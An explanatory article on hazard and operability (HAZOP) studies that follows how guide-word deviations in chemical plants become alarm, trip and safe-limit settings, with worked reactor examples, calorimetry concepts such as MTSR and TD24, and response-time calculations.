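# HAZOP deviation analysis as a source of operating limits, in process plants and for AI

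## What are a HAZOP study and an operating limit?

In a hazard and operability (HAZOP) study, a team reviews an industrial process one section at a time. For each section, the team asks how the process could depart from what its designers intended, why that might happen and what would follow. As well as hazards, the study covers operability problems, meaning trouble that hurts nobody, such as an unplanned shutdown or a batch of product that fails its specification.

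An operating limit is a value of a measured quantity, such as reactor temperature or tank level, beyond which the operators or the control system must bring the process back. A plant may also place other limits on the same quantity.

### The people, the papers and the worksheet

The standard reference for the method is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). It puts a trained and experienced study leader in charge of specialists from several disciplines, preferably with a recorder to take minutes. *Risk Assessment*, a set of university lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand, lists the basic team for a process plant as a project engineer, a commissioning manager, a process engineer, an instrument or electrical engineer and a safety engineer. An operating team leader, a maintenance engineer or someone from an equipment supplier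 may join them. The leader should have no responsibility for the process under review.

In *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, Crawley (2018), who co-wrote the Institution of Chemical Engineers' guide to the method, insists that HAZOP leaders must not identify problems themselves, even when they have met the same scenario before, because the team would lose heart. Leaders should instead draw problems out of the team, and notice the raised eyebrow or slight shake of the head from someone who disagrees but hasn't spoken up. They must also stop the meeting when the team tires, which Crawley says can happen in under five minutes. Haugen and Rausand advise against sessions of more than two hours.

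The team's most important drawing is the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the pipes, vessels, valves and instruments and how they connect. Haugen and Rausand also list flow diagrams, heat and material balances, equipment data sheets, safety data sheets for the materials, provisional operating instructions, and the procedures for start-up and emergency shutdown. A team can influence a design most at an early stage, but it needs a nearly complete design to examine. According to Haugen and Rausand, the usual compromise is to hold the study as a final check once the detailed design exists. Teams also study plants that are already running.

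A whole plant is too much to discuss at once, so the leader divides it into nodes. A node is the section of plant, procedural step or function that the team examines at one time, such as a pump, a heat exchanger or a length of pipe between two vessels. IEC calls it a "part" and extends the term to individual signals in a control system and even clauses in a contract. It recommends small parts where the system is complex or the risk is high, and larger ones elsewhere to save time. The team must be able to state the purpose of each node.

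That statement, the design intent, describes what the node is meant to do and over what range of conditions. It usually includes an activity, such as feeding a liquid to a reactor, and may also include quantities, such as a flow rate or a pressure. The intent can change with the state of the plant, so Haugen and Rausand recommend that the team consider each node in normal operation, at reduced throughput, and during start-up, routine shutdown and emergency shutdown.

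A parameter is an aspect of the design intent that the team can imagine varying, such as flow, temperature or composition. IEC distinguishes "properties", the essential features of a node, from "characteristics", the qualities such as temperature that describe those features further, but process engineers generally call both parameters. The team applies guide words to each parameter, which are a short list of standard prompts such as "no", "more" and "reverse". A guide word and a parameter together make a deviation, such as "more temperature". The deviation is the departure from the design intent, and the team has to find its causes and consequences.

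The last term on the worksheet is the safeguard, which is anything that prevents a deviation, detects it or reduces its consequences. Haugen and Rausand sort safeguards by what they do:

- detectors and alarms reveal the deviation;
- automatic controls compensate for it, for example by cutting the feed to an overfilling vessel;
- measures such as a blanket of inert gas over a flammable liquid stop it from arising;
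- trips, which are automatic shutdowns, stop it from getting worse;
- relief valves and vents let the pressure out.

IEC uses the broader word "control", and attaches a caution that controls do not always have the effect that people assume.

A fictional ammonia store in *Major Hazard Facilities* (2016), a guideline from the workplace safety regulator WorkSafe New Zealand, can serve as an example of a worksheet row. The guideline uses the store to illustrate a different technique, but the details also fit a HAZOP. The node is the storage tank and the deviation is "more temperature". A possible cause is heat from outside, such as the sun. The consequence is excess pressure and a release of ammonia, which people nearby could inhale and which could generate chlorine if it met the hypochlorite stored close by. The safeguards include pressure relief valves and a tank built for service at 50 °C.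 In the action column, the recorder might write that the process engineer is to confirm the relief valves' capacity, with a name and a date.

Teams filling in such a row need a rule about how much credit to give the safeguards. In *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, a review of HAZOP for researchers new to it, Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022) first assess the consequences without counting existing protective systems. They then record what the existing safeguards would change, and then what the proposed actions would change. For the ammonia tank, the team would write down the release even if everybody trusted the relief valves. Without that rule, a dangerous deviation can look harmless on paper, and nobody reading the sheet later would know how much depended on one valve.

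Regulation, contract and company policy determine whether the recorder writes down every deviation or only those that reveal a problem. In either case, the team's authority is narrow. IEC does not make developing remedies a primary aim of the examination, and the team passes its recommendations to the people responsible for the design. Crawley calls the study an audit and says that project managers who treat it as a problem-solving session have misunderstood it.

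### Where the method came from

The usual account of HAZOP begins in 1963 at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British chemical company. Ken Gee, a production manager, took "critical examination", a technique that ICI used to question management decisions, and applied it to the design of a new phenol plant. *Safety first* (2016), a history of ICI's safety work in the magazine C&I, reports that a team of three met three days a week for four months. They looked for possible deviations and their consequences, and found many hazards and operating problems that the designers would otherwise have missed. Trevor Kletz, later ICI's best-known safety adviser, called this the first recognisable HAZOP study. Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz* points out that people have often wrongly credited Kletz with the invention. He said he was too busy running existing plants at the time to take much interest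 in the new one.

Crawley gives a different account, dating the phenol review to 1964 and treating it as the precursor of the method. He says the fully developed version was first tried in 1968, on the boiler plant of an ICI unit called Olefines V, with Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell as chairs, so he celebrated the fiftieth anniversary in 2018. The two versions both trace the method to the phenol plant and differ mainly over which event counts as its beginning. None of these accounts mentions guide words at the phenol review, whereas Crawley describes the later method as challenging each parameter with a guide word. If pairing parameters with guide words defines a HAZOP study, 1968 is the better date for the first one.

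ICI had several reasons to want such a method. Its plants were growing quickly, and some were hard to operate. Crawley recalls a para-xylene unit that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that the company abandoned within six months of first starting it up. C&I reports that ICI also had serious fires in 1965, 1966 and 1967, all fatal.

Outsiders learned of the method some years later, when H. G. Lawley of ICI published the first paper on it in 1974. His colleagues Knowlton and Shipley followed with a guide in 1976, and the Chemical Industries Association, the British trade body, issued its own in 1977. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP*, a French engineering reference, gives this sequence. An explosion that killed 28 people at a chemical works at Flixborough, England, in June 1974 helped draw interest to the method, and the first HAZOP course open to people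 outside ICI, held soon afterwards, was full. Mocellin and colleagues date the method's origin to the 1970s, which fits its publication better than its invention.

IEC published its HAZOP standard, IEC 61882, in 2001 and revised it in 2016. By then the method had spread well beyond the chemical industry, and the revised edition's worked examples include a train protection system, an emergency plan and the sounding of horns in a train yard. The revision also aligned the standard's vocabulary with general risk-management standards, so IEC now describes a HAZOP study as a way to identify risks, whereas earlier descriptions used the word "hazards".

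### The layers of limit on one variable

Operators use limits in the daily running of a plant. An operator watching a temperature needs to know when to leave it alone, when to intervene, and when it is too late to intervene. A single limit cannot mark all three, so plants set several.

WorkSafe New Zealand calls the upper or lower limits whose breach could lead to a major incident "critical operating parameters". These limits define a safe operating window, which contains a smaller normal operating zone. The regulator places two bands between the normal zone and the edge of the window, first a "troubleshooting zone" and then a "buffer zone". The outer edge of the window is the never-exceed limit.

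That picture omits alarm and trip points, but we can infer where they belong from what they do. An alarm must sound while an operator still has time to find and correct the fault, so it belongs at the operating limit or low in the troubleshooting zone. A trip acts if troubleshooting fails, and it must leave some room above it because a hot vessel keeps heating for a time after the feed valve shuts. The diagram below shows the resulting layout for the temperature of an imaginary reactor, with invented figures.

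```
 temperature
      ^
      |      unsafe or uncertain zone
110 °C|----- SAFE LIMIT (never-exceed limit)
      |      buffer zone
 95 °C|----- TRIP POINT: automatic shutdown
      |      troubleshooting zone, alarm sounding
 85 °C|----- ALARM POINT: operator must act
      |      troubleshooting zone, no alarm yet
 80 °C|----- OPERATING LIMIT
      |      normal range
 70 °C|----- lower operating limit
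```

The lowest level is the normal range, where the process runs when nothing is wrong. The operating limit is the edge of that range, and beyond it the operators or the controls must correct the process. Crossing it is routine and may cause nothing worse than some poor product. Next is the alarm point, where the system alerts an operator to act, and then the trip point, where an automatic shutdown begins. The last is the safe limit, beyond which the plant's engineers consider operation unsafe.

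The margin is the distance from a trigger to the safe limit, here 25 degrees for the alarm and 15 for the trip. It has to cover the response time and the measurement error. Hardware also does not act at exactly its nominal value. For example, a pressure safety valve passes the regulator's sample standard if it opens within 2% of its set pressure.

WorkSafe New Zealand labels the top band "known unsafe or uncertain", so a safe limit can mark either the point where operation becomes dangerous or the point beyond which nobody knows whether it is safe. At 111 °C, the imaginary reactor might run away, or it might be fine and nobody has checked, and the number on the panel looks the same in both cases.

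Many variables need a matching set of lower limits. The regulator's examples include a minimum metal temperature, because steel can turn brittle in the cold, and a minimum cooling flow, because a reactor can lose its cooling water. Other examples have little to do with process conditions, such as the minimum number of staff on site, the number of fire pumps available and the maximum height of a stack of pallets. The regulator especially wants such limits where safety relies heavily on a worker responding correctly. Workers should have the limits to hand at all times, with clear guidance on what to do when a deviation occurs. If the process crosses a limit, the company should investigate and document the outcome.

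The word "deviation" is used both in the study and in the control room, but a HAZOP study does not by itself set an operating limit. The team records each deviation in words, for example more temperature, because of the sun, leading to excess pressure and a release of ammonia. The method is qualitative, and the guide word "more" does not specify an amount. The one temperature in the ammonia tank's row, 50 °C, came from the tank's design specification, and the team would have found the same deviation without it. An operator cannot act on "more", because the alarm and the trip each need a numerical setting, which leaves the question of how to get from the team's description to those numbers.

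## How do guide words turn a design intent into deviations?

A variable that the team never discusses in the study is unlikely to get an alarm or a trip afterwards, so the method for generating deviations matters a good deal. The team repeats a short routine for every node.

### The procedure, step by step

The steps below follow the 2001 edition of the IEC standard. According to Primatech's *Comparison of HAZOP Application Guide*, the new vocabulary in the 2016 edition should not change process safety practice.

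1. The leader chooses a node and marks it on the drawing.
2. Somebody who knows the design explains the node's design intent.
3. The team picks out the parameters in that explanation.
4. The leader takes one parameter and applies one guide word to it. If the pair makes no sense, or describes something that could not credibly happen, the team drops it.
5. The team looks for possible causes of the deviation.
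6. It works out the consequences.
7. It lists the existing safeguards.
8. If the safeguards look too weak, the recorder notes an action and the name of the person responsible for it.
9. The team returns to step 4 for any other meaning of the same pair, then for the next guide word and then for the next parameter. After the last parameter it moves to another node.

The NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), written for hazardous industry, present the later steps as a series of questions about "more flow". The team asks whether more flow is possible, whether it would be hazardous or stop the plant from running efficiently, and whether the operator would know about it. The team then asks what change to the plant or its methods would prevent it, make it less likely or protect against the results, and whether that change would be worth its cost. If not, the team has to think of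 another change or accept the hazard. Under the guidelines, the team also marks each pipe on the drawing with a dotted line in pale felt pen while discussing it, fills the line in when the discussion is finished, and adds any agreed changes in red.

Teams usually study the nodes in the order that material flows through the plant. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, starts with the pipes leading into the first major vessel, then covers the vessel and the pipes leading out. It allows about two hours for a small node and four to six hours or more for a complex one. It also recommends a "global" node for the whole process, because a flood or a power cut affects many nodes at once.

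IEC compares the work on one node to filling in a grid, with the guide words down the side and the parameters across the top. A team can go column by column or row by row, and the results should in principle be the same. Seven guide words and eight parameters give 56 squares, but several will be empty because the combination is meaningless. Primatech's example is "no temperature", which is meaningless because everything has some temperature.

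Other pairs, such as "as well as flow", seem empty until someone asks what else could happen while the liquid is flowing. It might react in the pipe and block it, as some plastics ingredients do, or it might foam. IEC asks the team to write down every sensible reading of a pair, and to add a cross-reference where two pairs lead to the same deviation.

Dropping a pair because it isn't credible takes more judgement. In one of IEC's examples, an operator starts a batch process by putting 12 kg of powder into a blender. The team dismisses "no powder" because the operator would see that the blender held far too little and the colour was much too bright. That is reasonable, but it depends on what the team believes an operator would notice on a busy day.

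### The guide words and their meanings

The table gives the seven basic guide words and the four that deal with timing. The meanings are IEC's, slightly shortened.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Complete negation of the intent | No flow | Nothing happens |
| More | Quantitative increase | Higher temperature | Amount |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Lower temperature | Amount |
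| As well as | Qualitative increase | Impurities in a liquid | Kind |
| Part of | Qualitative decrease | One ingredient missing from a mixture | Kind |
| Reverse | Logical opposite of the intent | Backflow in a pipe | Kind |
| Other than | Complete substitution | Transfer of the wrong material | Kind |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | Cooling starts too soon | Clock time |
| Late | Too late by the clock | Cooling starts too late | Clock time |
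| Before | Too soon in a sequence | Mixing precedes a step that it should follow | Order |
| After | Too late in a sequence | Heating follows a step that it should precede | Order |

Several of these guide words are easy to confuse. Primatech distinguishes them by how much of the intent is achieved. "No" means that none of it happens and nothing else does either, while "other than" means that something quite different happens instead. "As well as" means that all of the intent happens along with something extra, and "part of" means that only some of it happens. The NSW Department of Planning describes "as well as" and "part of" as quantitative changes, but IEC calls them qualitative. The department's wording looks like a mistake, because its own example of "as well as" is an impurity or an extra phase, such as gas in a liquid.

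Teams can adapt the list of guide words. The 2016 edition of the IEC standard presents its guide-word tables as examples, and the 2001 edition already let teams add words if they agreed on them before the examination began. Some words don't apply to every system; the 2001 table treats "reverse" as normally irrelevant to the signals in a programmable control system.

In batch plants, where people work through a list of operations, the guide words have slightly different meanings. Lihou's *The Role of Hazops in Getting It Right First Time* defines them by the cue that starts a step and the end-point that finishes it. "More" means overshooting the end-point, "less" means not reaching it, and "early" means starting ahead of the cue. The paper also includes "repeat", for an operator who adds the same amount twice or fails several times in a row to light a burner.

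### Changes of amount and changes of kind

The guide words "more" and "less" are especially useful for finding operating limits. The deviation "more temperature" identifies temperature as the variable to measure and shows that the limit is an upper one, so only the value is missing. "Less temperature" does the same for a lower limit.

"As well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than" describe a different kind of event, which often can't be measured on a scale and so can't be given a numerical limit. For example, a tank either contains the right chemical or it doesn't, so there is no maximum to set. The usual protection is either a condition that somebody can check, such as a passed identity test, or a change to the equipment that makes the event much less likely.

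The introductory worksheet in the 2001 IEC standard shows the same division. Two pumps feed materials A and B into a reactor, which may explode unless A is always in excess. The team examines the pipe that carries A. Six of the twelve rows come from "no", "more" and "less", and five of those lead to an alarm, usually with a trip that stops the pump for B. The other six come from "as well as", "reverse" and "other than". None of them adds a new alarm or trip, although two refine the flow trip already proposed, which must have its sensor close to the reactor and act fast enough. The response to "reverse" is a non-return valve, which lets liquid through in one direction only. This is a simplified teaching example, so it doesn't show how often real studies follow the pattern.

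In the same worksheet, "no" is much like an extreme case of "less". Both lead to the same low-level alarm and low-flow trip, since a trip set for too little flow also acts when there is none. For an activity that is either on or off, "no" leads to a yes/no condition instead.

The timing words divide similarly: "early" and "late" concern clock time, so they suggest a minimum or maximum time, while "before" and "after" concern order, so they call for a rule that one step must finish before another begins. In batch work, the operating instructions may already give the limit. Lihou's example of a cue for the next step is a temperature rising above 60 °C, and an operator who starts that step at 50 °C has broken the limit.

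A team can sometimes turn a change of kind into a change of amount by choosing a better parameter. Primatech gives the example of a team that applies "part of" to composition and gets "incorrect ratio of materials". The parameter there is the ratio, so if the concern is that it might rise or fall, "more ratio" and "less ratio" are better descriptions. Each can have a numerical limit, which "part of composition" could not. Similarly, when "as well as" raises the possibility of an impurity, such as water in a solvent, the team can ask how much water is too much.

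### One reactor as a worksheet

This example uses another imaginary reactor, hotter than the one in the earlier diagram. An operator fills it with a liquid and a catalyst, starts the stirrer and warms the mixture. A pump then feeds in a reactant from a tank at a set rate. The reaction gives off heat. Cooling water in a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away, and the temperature normally stays between 100 and 120 °C. When the feed ends, the operator keeps the mixture hot for a fixed time so that the last of the reactant can react, and then empties the vessel.

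Most studies would treat the feed pipe and the vessel as separate nodes, but this example combines them to keep it short. Primatech calls such a combination a "super node" and warns that, although it speeds up the study, it risks missing scenarios.

IEC suggests breaking a design intent into a material, an activity, a source and a destination. For this node, the material is the reactant, the source is its tank and the destination is the reactor. The activities are feeding at the set rate, stirring, cooling to keep the temperature between 100 and 120 °C, and holding the mixture hot. The team can take the parameters it needs from that description: the identity and purity of the reactant, the feed rate, the starting mixture, stirring, temperature, holding time and the order of the steps.

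The design already includes a controller that opens the cooling valve further as the temperature rises, and a bursting disc, a thin plate that breaks under excess pressure and vents the vessel. As with the ammonia tank, the consequences in the table assume that no safeguard works. The right-hand column, which gives the type of limit, is an addition to the standard worksheet. All the entries are invented, and a real team would fill many more rows.

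| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No** stirring | Motor fails or shaft breaks | Unreacted feed builds up, then reacts all at once when mixing resumes | Lamp showing that the motor is running, which does not detect a broken shaft | Stop the feed automatically when stirring stops | Yes/no: feed only while the stirrer is turning |
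| **More** temperature | Cooling water fails | Reaction speeds up and gives off still more heat; vessel may burst | Temperature controller, useless without water; bursting disc | Add an alarm, and a trip that stops the feed | Number: maximum temperature |
| **More** feed flow | Feed valve sticks open | Reaction gives off heat faster than the jacket can remove it | Temperature controller, up to the jacket's capacity | Add a high-flow alarm and trip | Number: maximum feed rate |
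| **Less** temperature | Cooling valve sticks open | Reaction slows and unreacted feed builds up | None | Stop the feed when the mixture is too cold | Number: minimum temperature for feeding |
| Water **as well as** reactant | Tanker arrives with water in it | Side reaction gives off gas and raises the pressure | Supplier's certificate; bursting disc | Test each delivery before unloading | Yes/no: delivery has passed the test, which itself needs a number |
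| **Part of** the starting mixture | Operator forgets the catalyst | Feed does not react and builds up | Operator signs a batch sheet | Have a second person confirm the catalyst | Yes/no: feed only after confirmation |
| **Reverse** feed flow | Reactor pressure exceeds pump pressure | Reactor contents enter the feed tank and may react there | None | Fit a non-return valve | Design change |
| Reactant **other than** the right one | Driver unloads into the wrong tank | Unknown; depends on the chemical | Delivery papers | Test identity before unloading; fit a different coupling for each chemical | Yes/no condition and design change |
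| **Early** end to the hot period | Operator misreads the clock | Unreacted feed passes to the next vessel | Batch sheet | Lock the outlet valve until the time is up | Number: minimum holding time |
| **Late** emptying | Next vessel is full | Hot product starts to decompose | None | Cool the batch if it has to wait | Number: maximum holding time |
| Feeding **before** stirring | Operator skips a step | Unreacted feed builds up | Operating instructions | Use the same automatic stop as for "no stirring" | Yes/no: stirrer first, then feed |
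| Catalyst **after** feeding | Operator tries to correct an omission | All the built-up feed reacts at once | None | Forbid late addition and write a recovery procedure | Yes/no: no catalyst once feeding has begun |

Loss of cooling leads most directly to a limit. The team knows it needs a maximum temperature, which must be above 120 °C because the plant reaches that temperature in normal operation. To find the value, the team has to calculate how fast this mixture heats up after cooling is lost.

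Loss of stirring is harder to handle because the temperature can stay in its normal range, or even fall, while unreacted material collects. With little mixing there is little reaction, so the vessel produces less heat. A high-temperature trip would do nothing until the material had started to react, and by then there might be too much of it for the cooling to handle. The plant therefore needs a condition on the stirrer. Even a yes-or-no condition such as "the stirrer is turning" involves a number, because an engineer has to decide how to detect it, perhaps from the shaft speed or the power that the motor draws.

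A cold reactor is dangerous for the same reason. If the temperature drops enough to slow the reaction while the pump keeps running, unreacted feed builds up in the vessel, and warming it again to recover the batch could make it all react at once. Many people would expect trouble only from overheating, but a team that applied "more" to temperature and skipped "less" would leave the plant without a lower temperature limit.

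The cause and remedy in the backflow row come from the IEC worksheet. The remedy, a non-return valve, gives the operator no number to watch. But such valves can leak or stick, so a cautious team might also set a numerical limit by requiring the pump's pressure to stay above the reactor's by some minimum.

The consequence column is nearly useless for the wrong reactant. IEC's own example lists the consequence as unknown because it would depend on the material. The team in that example accepts this because somebody analyses each tanker's contents before unloading. That is reasonable, since a yes/no test can detect any wrong chemical it can distinguish from the right one, including one that nobody at the meeting thought of.

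### Writing a cause or a result in place of the deviation

Beginners often enter a cause or consequence in the deviation column instead of the deviation itself. Primatech gives examples from maintenance work. If a team applies "reverse" to the step "replace check valve" (a non-return valve), the deviation is that someone installs the valve backwards. A novice may write "improper maintenance", which is the cause, or "no flow", which is a deviation of flow that a backwards valve can cause by blocking the pipe. If the team applies "other than" to the step "replace gasket", the deviation is a gasket of the wrong specification, and "leak" is its consequence.

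Confusing a deviation with its cause or consequence affects the limit. Suppose the reactor team wrote "cooling failure" where it should have written "more temperature". It would examine the water supply and perhaps put an alarm on it, but it might never consider the other causes of high temperature that Haugen and Rausand list, including hot surroundings, a fire, failed heat-exchanger tubes and a faulty controller. A limit on temperature covers all of these because it applies whatever the cause. If the team wrote "runaway reaction" instead, it would have named the consequence, and an alarm triggered by a runaway reaction comes too late to prevent one.

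The same event can be a cause in one node and a deviation in another. In the cooling-water pipe, "less flow" is a deviation and may need its own lower limit. An alarm there would sound sooner than one on the reactor, since the water stops before the vessel heats up, but it would not detect heating caused by a fire, so it may well be worth having both alarms.

For doubtful entries, Primatech suggests asking what aspect of the process the deviation concerns. A missing ingredient concerns composition, so the team takes composition as the parameter and uses the definitions to choose the guide word "part of".

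### Taking parameters from a checklist

Some teams never write out the design intent. They take flow, pressure, level and temperature from a standard list, pair these with the guide words "more" and "less", and work through the resulting deviations. Primatech thinks this probably causes teams to miss scenarios. It recommends first describing the intent of each node, then extracting the parameters from that description.

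The imaginary reactor shows how this could happen. NSW Department of Planning reprints a line-by-line list from Orica Risk Engineering, formerly part of ICI's Australian business. The list covers flow, level, pressure, temperature, impurities, reactions and several other headings, but not stirring. An alert team might still reach the stirrer through "reactions" or through the heading on whether equipment is operable. Haugen and Rausand include stirring in their list of parameters, so a team using that list would find it at once. If the intent is written down, neither list matters much, because the description includes the word "stirred".

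Ready-made pairs save time, and an inexperienced group can use them. The NSW list consists largely of such pairs, with "high" and "low" already attached to flow, level, pressure and temperature, and the department's sample study of a kerosene distillation unit uses a similar set. IEC is much stricter and objects to software that replaces the study leader with a checklist of pairs. It says such packages will find many hazards and print something that looks like a HAZOP worksheet, but lack the rigour of working from the system itself and are of limited use outside continuous processes. IEC also rejects the term "checklist HAZOP" in the 2016 edition of its standard.

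Each position makes sense for a different kind of plant. A checklist will probably cover a pipe that carries one liquid from a tank to a pump, because the intent is ordinary. The reactor depends on stirring, a catalyst and the right order of steps, and a list of flows and pressures could cover the whole vessel without producing a limit for any of them.

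## How does a deviation become a number?

For loss of cooling, the reactor worksheet called for a high-temperature alarm and a trip but gave no value for either. The data needed to set these values depend on the entry in the consequence column. The engineer needs the pressure rating of a vessel that may burst, or laboratory tests on contents that may decompose. In both cases, the engineer also needs to know how long the alarm or trip takes to work.

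### What the equipment can withstand

Manufacturers rate each vessel, pipe and machine for a maximum pressure and temperature. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) describes how the engineering contractor Amec Foster Wheeler uses these ratings. The exact conditions at which equipment would fail may be unknown, so the company treats the design limit as the point of danger. For a pressure vessel, that limit is the maximum allowable working pressure.

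The vessel would probably survive somewhat more pressure. The *CHEF Manual* (2020), the US Center for Chemical Process Safety's guide to hazard calculations, says that a vessel may hold at more than one and a half times its rated pressure. But corrosion or a hidden flaw can eliminate that margin, so it is a poor basis for a limit.

Vessels joined by an open pipe share a pressure, so the one with the lowest rating sets the limit for all of them. Suppose the imaginary reactor is rated for 6 bar and its vapour passes to a condenser rated for 3 bar. The limit is then 3 bar in both, although the worksheet row for the reactor may not include the condenser. If the vapour reaches 3 bar when the mixture is at 170 °C, the equipment limits the temperature to 170 °C.

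The weakest part may be a length of pipe, which can fail from cold as well as heat. According to CCPS, ordinary carbon steel can fracture below about −29 °C, and PVC pipe tends to bend or fail as it approaches 80 °C.

### What the chemicals can do

When cooling fails, the worst case is that no heat escapes at all. Engineers call such conditions adiabatic. The adiabatic temperature rise is the amount by which a mixture would heat itself if it kept all the heat of its own reaction:

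```
                               heat released per gram of mixture
adiabatic temperature rise  =  ---------------------------------
                               heat capacity per gram per degree
```

CCPS calculates the temperature and pressure reached when concentrated sulfuric acid is diluted with water to half strength. The mixing releases about 90 calories per gram of solution, and each gram takes 0.47 calories to warm by 1 °C, so the temperature rises by about 191 °C. A mixture that started at 25 °C would end at about 216 °C. In a closed vessel the pressure would then be about 13 atmospheres, which the engineer can compare with the vessel's pressure rating.

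The next quantity is the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction, usually shortened to MTSR. This is the temperature that the intended reaction alone could reach after cooling fails. HEL Group's *Defining Criticality Classes*, a set of slides from an equipment maker, gives it as the process temperature plus the adiabatic temperature rise. In a reactor with a continuous feed, the full rise applies only if none of the reactant has reacted yet. If the feed stops when the cooling does, only the unreacted part can still give off heat:

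```
MTSR = process temperature + (unreacted fraction × adiabatic temperature rise)
```

Suppose the imaginary reactor has an adiabatic rise of 100 °C and is running at 120 °C, the top of its normal range. If cooling fails, the mixture can reach 130 °C when a tenth of the reactant is unreacted, and 170 °C when half is. A stopped stirrer or a cold reactor can cause unreacted material to build up, which CCPS calls "pooling".

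A hot mixture may also start a second, unintended reaction, often a decomposition that releases far more heat. To judge that danger, chemists estimate the time to maximum rate, which is how long a mixture at a given temperature, losing no heat, would take to reach the fastest point of its runaway. The hotter it starts, the shorter the time. The temperature from which it takes 24 hours has the symbol TD24, as NETZSCH's *Determination of TD24 by ARC*, a paper from an instrument maker, explains. CCPS gives this approximate formula:

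```
                           R × T²
time to maximum rate  =  ---------
                           q × E
```

Here T is the starting temperature in kelvins, q is the rate at which the mixture heats itself at that temperature, R is the gas constant, and E is the activation energy, which determines how steeply the reaction speeds up with temperature. Suppose an imaginary decomposition has an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol and the mixture heats itself by 0.65 °C an hour at 160 °C. The formula gives a time to maximum rate of 24 hours, so TD24 is 160 °C. Self-heating that slow would be hard to notice in a working plant. The same mixture would reach its maximum rate in less than eight hours from 180 °C, and in less than three from 200 °C.

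TD24 is mainly used for comparison with the MTSR. If the MTSR is lower, NETZSCH considers the risk of a runaway low, because the intended reaction can't heat the mixture enough to set off the second one. A higher MTSR doesn't always make a runaway unavoidable, although NETZSCH says it does, and NETZSCH itself recognises intermediate classes of risk. The usual scheme, which Francis Stoessel published in 1993, has five classes and also takes account of the maximum temperature that the equipment technically permits. In an open vessel this is the boiling point, where evaporation carries heat away.

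In the imaginary reactor, the batch with a tenth of its reactant unreacted stays well below TD24, but the batch with half unreacted exceeds it. The engineer has two candidates for the safe limit, 170 °C from the condenser and 160 °C from the decomposition, and chooses the lower.

### How the laboratory finds these temperatures

All these figures come from calorimetry, the measurement of heat. In *Process Safety Scale up aspects of nitric acid*, a presentation from the testing firm Fauske & Associates, Knoechel uses three kinds of test for different purposes.

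- **Reaction calorimetry** runs the intended recipe on a small scale and measures its heat. Dividing by the heat capacity gives the adiabatic rise. Comparing the heat released so far with the amount fed shows how much reactant is still waiting to react.
- **Differential scanning calorimetry (DSC)** heats a tiny sample, commonly by 10 °C a minute, and records any heat that it gives off or absorbs. It is relatively cheap and reveals unintended reactions, but it does not measure pressure.
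- **Adiabatic calorimetry** prevents a larger sample from losing heat and follows what it does. The accelerating rate calorimeter, the best-known instrument of this type, records the self-heating rate and the pressure as the temperature climbs. A chemist can fit q and E to that record and calculate TD24.

In Knoechel's example, the intended reaction gave off a lot of heat, and DSC on the finished mixture detected a second reaction at about 146 °C. The adiabatic test was meant to show whether the first reaction could set off the second if cooling failed.

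A figure like 146 °C is the temperature at which DSC first detects the second reaction. One rule of thumb sets the limit 50 °C below that, which would give 96 °C for Knoechel's mixture. CCPS calls the rule "not very accurate", because reactions don't start at a set temperature but get faster as the temperature rises. A fast scan makes DSC less sensitive, so a large vessel that holds its heat may show the same reaction at a much lower temperature.

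CCPS prefers to calculate the temperature of no return, above which the mixture produces heat faster than the vessel loses it. This temperature depends on the vessel as well as the chemicals. A small vessel has more surface for its volume and loses heat more easily, so its temperature of no return can be 50 °C or more above that of a large insulated one. A company that moves a recipe to a bigger reactor therefore needs to recalculate the limit, even if it changes nothing else.

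The formula for time to maximum rate also fails for some substances. An autocatalytic mixture can appear stable for a long time before its reaction accelerates, and CCPS warns against using the formula for such reactions. ASTM, a standards body, publishes a procedure for calculating time to maximum rate from DSC data but says that nobody should use it to predict actual performance. Mettler Toledo, which makes calorimeters, advises the utmost caution with such estimates. An engineer who writes 160 °C on a drawing is judging from a fitted curve, and another laboratory might well have arrived at 155 °C.

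### How long a response takes

After a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, a group of companies, trade unions and regulators wrote detailed advice on response times, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). The advice divides an operator's response into observing the alarm, diagnosing the fault, planning what to do and doing it. The operator has to finish all four steps before the process passes the point of no return.

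The last step may be as quick as closing a valve from the control room, or it may mean radioing a colleague to walk to a hand-operated valve. HSE warns that the people analysing a hazard often find the correct response obvious and allow too little time for it. They should consider how long a new operator would need, or an experienced one who has never seen the alarm, which is quite likely on a well-run site.

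Akintoye and Harrow count an alarm as a safeguard only if it allows at least 20 to 30 minutes, a figure they take from EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems. HSE sets no such minimum and asks that each case be assessed.

An automatic trip is much faster, but it still takes time for the sensor to register the change, for the logic to process the signal, and for a valve to close or a pump to stop. The process itself may then take a while to react.

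### From the safe limit to the trip and the alarm

With the safe limit and the response times, the engineer can work backwards to the two settings:

```
trip point  = safe limit − (rate of rise × time for the trip to take effect)
                         − measurement error

alarm point = trip point − (rate of rise × operator response time)
```

Suppose the reactor heats up by 2 °C a minute after its cooling fails, the trip takes 5 minutes to take effect, the thermometer may read 3 °C low, and the operator needs 10 minutes. The second column of figures repeats the calculation for 3 °C a minute. All the figures are illustrative.

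| | Rise of 2 °C/min | Rise of 3 °C/min |
|---|---|---|
| Safe limit | 160 °C | 160 °C |
| Heating while the trip takes effect (5 min) | 10 °C | 15 °C |
| Measurement error | 3 °C | 3 °C |
| **Trip point** | **147 °C** | **142 °C** |
| Heating while the operator responds (10 min) | 20 °C | 30 °C |
| **Alarm point** | **127 °C** | **112 °C** |
| Top of the normal range | 120 °C | 120 °C |

The layout works when the temperature rises at 2 °C a minute. The alarm sounds 7 °C above the normal range, and the operator then has 10 minutes before the trip acts.

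At 3 °C a minute, the alarm point falls inside the normal range of 100 to 120 °C. The alarm would sound during normal batches, and operators would learn to ignore it. Raising the alarm point to 125 °C would stop the false alarms but leave the operator less than six minutes to respond. This alarm can't serve as a safeguard at any setting, so the plant has to rely on the trip or find an earlier warning, such as low flow in the cooling-water pipe.

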